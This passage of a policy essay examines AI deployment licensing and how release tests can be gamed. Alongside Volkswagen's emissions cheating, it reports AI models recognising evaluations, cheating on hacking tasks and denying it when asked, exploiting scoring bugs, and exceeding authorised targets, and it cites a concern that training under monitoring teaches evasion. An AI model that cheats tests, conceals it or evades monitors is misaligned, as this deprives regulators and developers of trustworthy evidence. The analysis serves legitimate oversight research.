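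Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, takes the argument furthest. He complains that audits produce reports when society needs licences, and proposes to score each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, human control and auditability. A regulator would approve the use only if the lowest score reached the threshold:

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Suppose the threshold τ is 60 and Corvid scores 90, 85, 80, 75 and 55. Its average is 77, but the 55 keeps it off the market. For safety-critical uses, even the low end of each score's margin of error would have to reach the threshold. If required evidence were missing, the regulator would refuse the application or pass it to human reviewers. (Risk and effects on outsiders would have to run backwards for the formula to work, because he defines both as amounts of harm.)

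This would give a developer a clear answer, which Anthropic did not have in June. But the blueprint assumes that somebody can measure a quality such as alignment well enough to decide whether a product is legal. Saparning also lists credit ratings among the models to imitate, although American regulators have spent years removing such ratings from their rules.

The most serious objection to a veto comes from the FDA's critics, who argue that reviewers have more to fear from approving a harmful product than from delaying a useful one. The deadline in Gottheimer's bill would limit such delays, but the veto would lapse whenever the NSA had too much work to finish a review in time.

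The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The regulator could have the power to stop sales of products already on the market instead of a veto before release. A harder problem for Britain is that most leading developers are American and could release their models elsewhere first. UK AISI's loss of early access showed how little control the country has over what its testers see. The committee could reply that UK AISI was weak because it relied only on goodwill, and that a regulator able to restrict sales in Britain would have bargaining power.

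### The case for keeping evaluators out of the decision

Engineers will probably speak more freely to an evaluator who cannot cancel their project. Aviation investigators also benefit from a ban on using their reports in lawsuits, but no comparable ban covers METR's reports. An evaluator without a veto can publish a worrying but uncertain result early, whereas one that has to defend a refusal in court will want to be sure first. Barr and Tarullo made much the same argument for separating stress tests from capital requirements. An evaluator that has approved a model also has a reason to play down later evidence against it.

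Supporters of separation also hope that companies will give more access to evaluators who pose less of a threat. Anthropic gave METR almost the same access as its own risk staff, without giving it any say over releases. But UK AISI had no power over releases either, and it still lost access. The NTSB has a legal right to enter factories and hangars, and a law could give AI evaluators a similar right of access without giving them a veto.

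A body without a veto can still face political interference. CAISI could not block a release, yet the White House removed its director and stopped its publications. A body with a veto would presumably attract more pressure, because companies would have more to gain from influencing it. Fixed terms, a separate budget and a legal duty to publish are better protections than withholding a veto, though the dismissal of Alvin Brown suggests that even fixed terms may not prevent removal.

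The main objection to separating investigation from decisions is that nobody has to act on what the evaluators find. Anthropic can answer that METR sees models while there is still time to change them and may tell the public if the company hides something. That constrains a company that presents itself as careful, but the constraint would be stronger if Anthropic also promised to answer each of METR's findings in writing before a release, as the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB within 90 days.

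Anthropic gave the collective action problem as its reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. That problem is also a reason to do more than separate investigation from decision, because an evaluator who only advises does nothing to solve it, while a rule that stopped every developer at the same point would.

### The case against any gate

The Trump administration disclaimed compulsory licensing in its order of 2 June. Opponents of gates point to the benefits lost through delay, which Peltzman tried to measure for drugs and nobody has measured for AI. They also doubt that the tests are good enough. Anthropic already finds it hard to rule out that a model has crossed one of its own thresholds, and a law would not make that judgement more exact. Finally, officials who can block a product can also favour one company over another.

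The administration's conduct is the strongest objection to its position. Its officials forced Claude Fable 5 off the market and, on Altman's account, approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one. They could reply that acting against one model for a specific reason is narrower than licensing all of them, but that is hard to reconcile with the official's expectation that every model at Mythos's level would go through the administration. Developers therefore already face some of the delay and favouritism that opponents of licensing fear.

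OpenAI's objection is more limited. It has supported government testing but does not want the GPT-5.6 process to become permanent. Critics can answer that OpenAI alone decided GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, because nobody outside the company had authority over that decision. OpenAI can point out that it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its own training without being ordered to. Those costly decisions deserve credit, but they were voluntary, and OpenAI could choose differently in the future.

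Fear of concentrated power is a stronger argument against some gates than others. US aviation has both prior approval and a separate investigator. An airliner can't carry passengers without the FAA's certificate, while the NTSB investigates accidents and has no power to approve anything. When the FAA's oversight of Boeing failed, the NTSB was free to point it out. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would both test models and decide whether to approve them. Published accounts of the bill mention no independent body that would investigate the NSA's role if a model it had reviewed caused serious harm. Congress could add one, with a right to see the NSA's tests and a duty to publish what it safely could.

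## What happens to a test once release depends on it

Separating testers from decision-makers protects the testers' judgement, but a company's incentives can still undermine the test. If a good score lets a company sell its product, the company has a reason to look for the cheapest way to get one, which may not be to make the product safer. The score may then stop predicting what the product will do in use.

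### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about central banks' attempts to steer the economy using relationships they had found in past statistics. He claimed that such a relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

People usually shorten Goodhart's law to the rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. This omits Goodhart's point that a relationship between two things breaks down. Suppose models that refused most hacking requests in the laboratory have also refused most of those from customers. If a regulator then requires a 95 per cent refusal rate in the laboratory for release, developers will work on laboratory refusals. The rate will still be accurate for the laboratory, but the regulator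 may learn much less from it about how the models respond to customers.

This can happen without any bad intent. A developer that builds 20 versions of Corvid and releases the one with the best safety score has selected partly for luck, so that version will probably score worse on a second test. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such selection effects from adversarial cases, in which someone who knows the measure exploits it.

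The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils spent their lessons memorising answers.

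Neither law describes how fast a test loses its value, and Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The speed depends largely on whether a good result is easier to fake than to earn. To get five stars in a head-on crash test, a carmaker more or less has to build a car that protects people in head-on crashes, but good results on exhaust emissions tests turned out to be much easier to fake.

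### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stating that it meets emission standards. A car's release therefore depends partly on the emissions test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the test for model years 2009 to 2015.

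Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software could tell when a test was under way. It recognized the official procedure from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, according to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the test. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* puts the number of these cars in the United States at roughly 482,000.

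A fixed, published procedure let the EPA compare every manufacturer's cars on equal terms, but it also meant that Volkswagen knew exactly what a test looked like. Volkswagen had a reason to cheat because it needed the certificate to sell its cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, first noticed the gap between the cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Regulators then asked Volkswagen about it for more than a year. The company admitted to using the software only after they made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

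A week after the notice, the EPA wrote to tell all manufacturers that it was adding checks to find such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

### What an AI developer can do about a test

A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. Under the Chinese rules, for example, the provider puts together its own test questions, so only those the regulator adds are new to it. Training on similar questions is harder to judge. Campbell noted that educators were still arguing about whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests.

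After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra could have scored zero because OpenAI had cured the general tendency or because it had trained the model on situations that resemble the test. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its limits.

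Developers also choose the conditions of a test. Corvid's score depended on whether its safeguards were on, and would also change with the tools and time the model had. A developer that wants a model to look harmless therefore has a reason to give it few tools. Even if an outside tester chooses the conditions, the developer can still limit the tester's access. Apollo's narrowed pilot at OpenAI may end without a finding, and a rule that stops only models proven dangerous would then allow the model's release.

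Testers can come under pressure even when nobody asks them to change a result. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The polluting plants in Gujarat and the bond issuers paid their examiners, which gave them more direct influence than OpenAI had over METR.

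METR's later work at Anthropic mattered more, because it concerned one of the company's own thresholds. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models.

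Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes the case where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said its models had not reached that threshold. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, it made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is slightly below the threshold, but the top of METR's range is far above it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

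Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. It may have good commercial reasons, and METR said Anthropic had shared more than METR expected. But outsiders cannot check the figure that the answer largely depends on, and the threshold would bind the same company that decided what to remove.

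### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect tests. A developer may therefore give a regulator a misleading result in good faith.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers, some of whom work at UK AISI, collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each one was. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's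 older ones.

These models were answering a direct question about a finished record, which is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on what they notice. They also found that the style of the record affected the answers, with all the models tending to classify sessions written by one Claude model as real use. The models may therefore be partly recognizing a writing style rather than a test.

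A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. A tester therefore cannot correct for recognition by lowering every score a little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was in a test. The evaluator was right not to give an opinion it could not support, but a release rule would still have to specify whether a model may go on sale without an assessment.

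### One model, three results

A model can also get a good score by breaking the rules of the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set of software tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is:

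chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the human needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Its estimate for the model depended on how it scored those attempts.

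| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; the tasks are not reliable at this length |

Suppose a law blocked the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual method, which gives 11.3 hours, and fail under both alternatives, one of which gives 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lower figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier, while the higher one is nearly seven working weeks.

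The usual method, which gives a model a lower score the more it cheats, makes sense for measuring how much assigned work a model can do. But in a test for danger, the lower score makes the model look safer, even though finding ways around the rules may itself be a dangerous skill.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable judgement, but it relies partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

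*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that even before cheating became a concern, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It also removed 15 tasks, changed the definitions of 40, and revised the human time estimates of 26, including 13 whose definitions it also changed. Only some of these changes corrected mistakes, but a release gate that used the old set would have relied partly on tasks that METR later dropped or rewrote.

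METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the answers, so the results take longer to produce and are easier to dispute.

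AI systems also do better on tests than in real use, even when nobody cheats. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He may be right about messy research projects, but a regulator should not assume that benchmarks overstate hacking ability by as much. Hacking is closer to what benchmarks measure, because an attack on a computer either works or fails.

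Newer models from some companies appear to cheat less. Around the beginning of December, the security firm Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, against 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*). Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's test but 11 per cent on CheatBench, a different test (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*), so under a legal limit of 5 per cent it would pass the first and fail the second.

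A falling cheating rate is good news only if testers still catch most of the cheating. METR wrote in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training under monitoring can teach a model to evade its monitors. Neither statement shows that GPT-6.2 Astra does so.

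### How much gaming a gate can survive

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the 95 safe ones. On average, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and passes 1 dangerous model and 85.5 safe ones.

chance that a flagged model is dangerous = 4 / (4 + 9.5) ≈ 30%

chance that a passed model is dangerous = 1 / (1 + 85.5) ≈ 1.2%

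Most flagged models are safe, because safe models are so much more common. Whether 1.2 per cent is low enough to allow a release depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let D be the cost of delaying a safe model, H the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model costs pH on average, and holding it costs (1 − p)D. The decision-holder should hold it if:

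pH > (1 − p)D

p(H + D) > D

p > D / (D + H)

If the harm is 50 times the loss from delay, the risk limit is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Models that pass are below this limit and flagged ones are far above it, so the decision-holder can follow the test. Without a test, every model would carry a 5 per cent risk, and the decision-holder would have to hold all 100 under the rule.

Now suppose developers learn to game the test, and it catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models. It misses 3 of the 5 and still passes 85.5 safe ones:

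chance that a passed model is dangerous = 3 / (3 + 85.5) ≈ 3.4%

That is above the limit, so a pass no longer justifies release. With these numbers, the test has to catch about 66 per cent of dangerous models for a pass to justify release.

| Situation, per 100 models | Dangerous models released | Safe models held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test catches 80 per cent | 1 | 9.5 | 59.5D |
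| The test catches 40 per cent and nobody knows | 3 | 9.5 | 159.5D |
| The test catches 40 per cent and the decision-holder, knowing this, holds everything | 0 | 95 | 95D |

Gaming a test does the most damage while it is secret. Once the people who decide on release find out, much of the harm falls on developers of safe models, who can no longer show that their models are safe by passing. Honest developers therefore have a commercial reason to want a test that their rivals cannot game.

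Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous, and people disagree widely about H. Someone who thinks the harm is only 20 times as bad as delay would set the limit at 4.8 per cent and accept the gamed test. Much of a dispute over a test result may therefore be about the size of the harm, which the formula cannot determine.

### Remedies and what they cost

Testers can keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Marcus writes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR left most of its original tasks unpublished for this reason. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they never see, and a developer that fails has little basis for an appeal. Secrecy also weakens when a tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's own computers, unless the developer agrees not to keep them. Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from recognising that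 it is being tested.

Varying the conditions helps with that, as it did for the EPA. Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work and change them between rounds. But the more they vary the conditions, the harder it is to compare two models or to tell a developer in advance what it must achieve. American banks sued the Federal Reserve over its unpublished stress-test models for much the same reason. Realistic tasks may also require records of what customers do, which raises privacy questions.

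A second test of a different kind can make up for weaknesses in the first. In the example above, suppose a model must pass two independent tests, each of which catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of safe ones. A model that passes both has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, but the number of safe models held rises from 9.5 to about 18. If developers game one test so that it catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models, the risk is still only 0.8 per cent. If they do the same to both, it is 2.3 per cent, again above the limit. These figures assume that the tests fail for unrelated reasons, but a model that recognises tests in general could pass both. The second piece of evidence should therefore come from somewhere other than a test, such as records of how the company's own staff use the model.

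Monitoring after release finds what the laboratory missed, as road measurements did with Volkswagen. It can also make an earlier release acceptable. If monitoring lets the developer stop a dangerous model early enough to halve the harm, H falls to 25D and the limit rises to 3.8 per cent, so a model with a 3.4 per cent risk could go on sale. Early stopping works only for harm that builds up slowly and for models the developer can switch off. Monitoring also requires watching what customers do.

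An approval can also expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when conditions change, and a fixed expiry date would add protection against tests that have become too easy or too familiar. It would also mean more work for testers, who are already scarce. If 20 models need a new approval every six months, reviewers face 40 reviews a year before they look at anything new, and each review shows developers more of the secret questions. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when an approval expires before anyone has repeated the test. Withdrawing the model would penalize its customers for a shortage of reviewers, but leaving it on sale would make the expiry date a formality.
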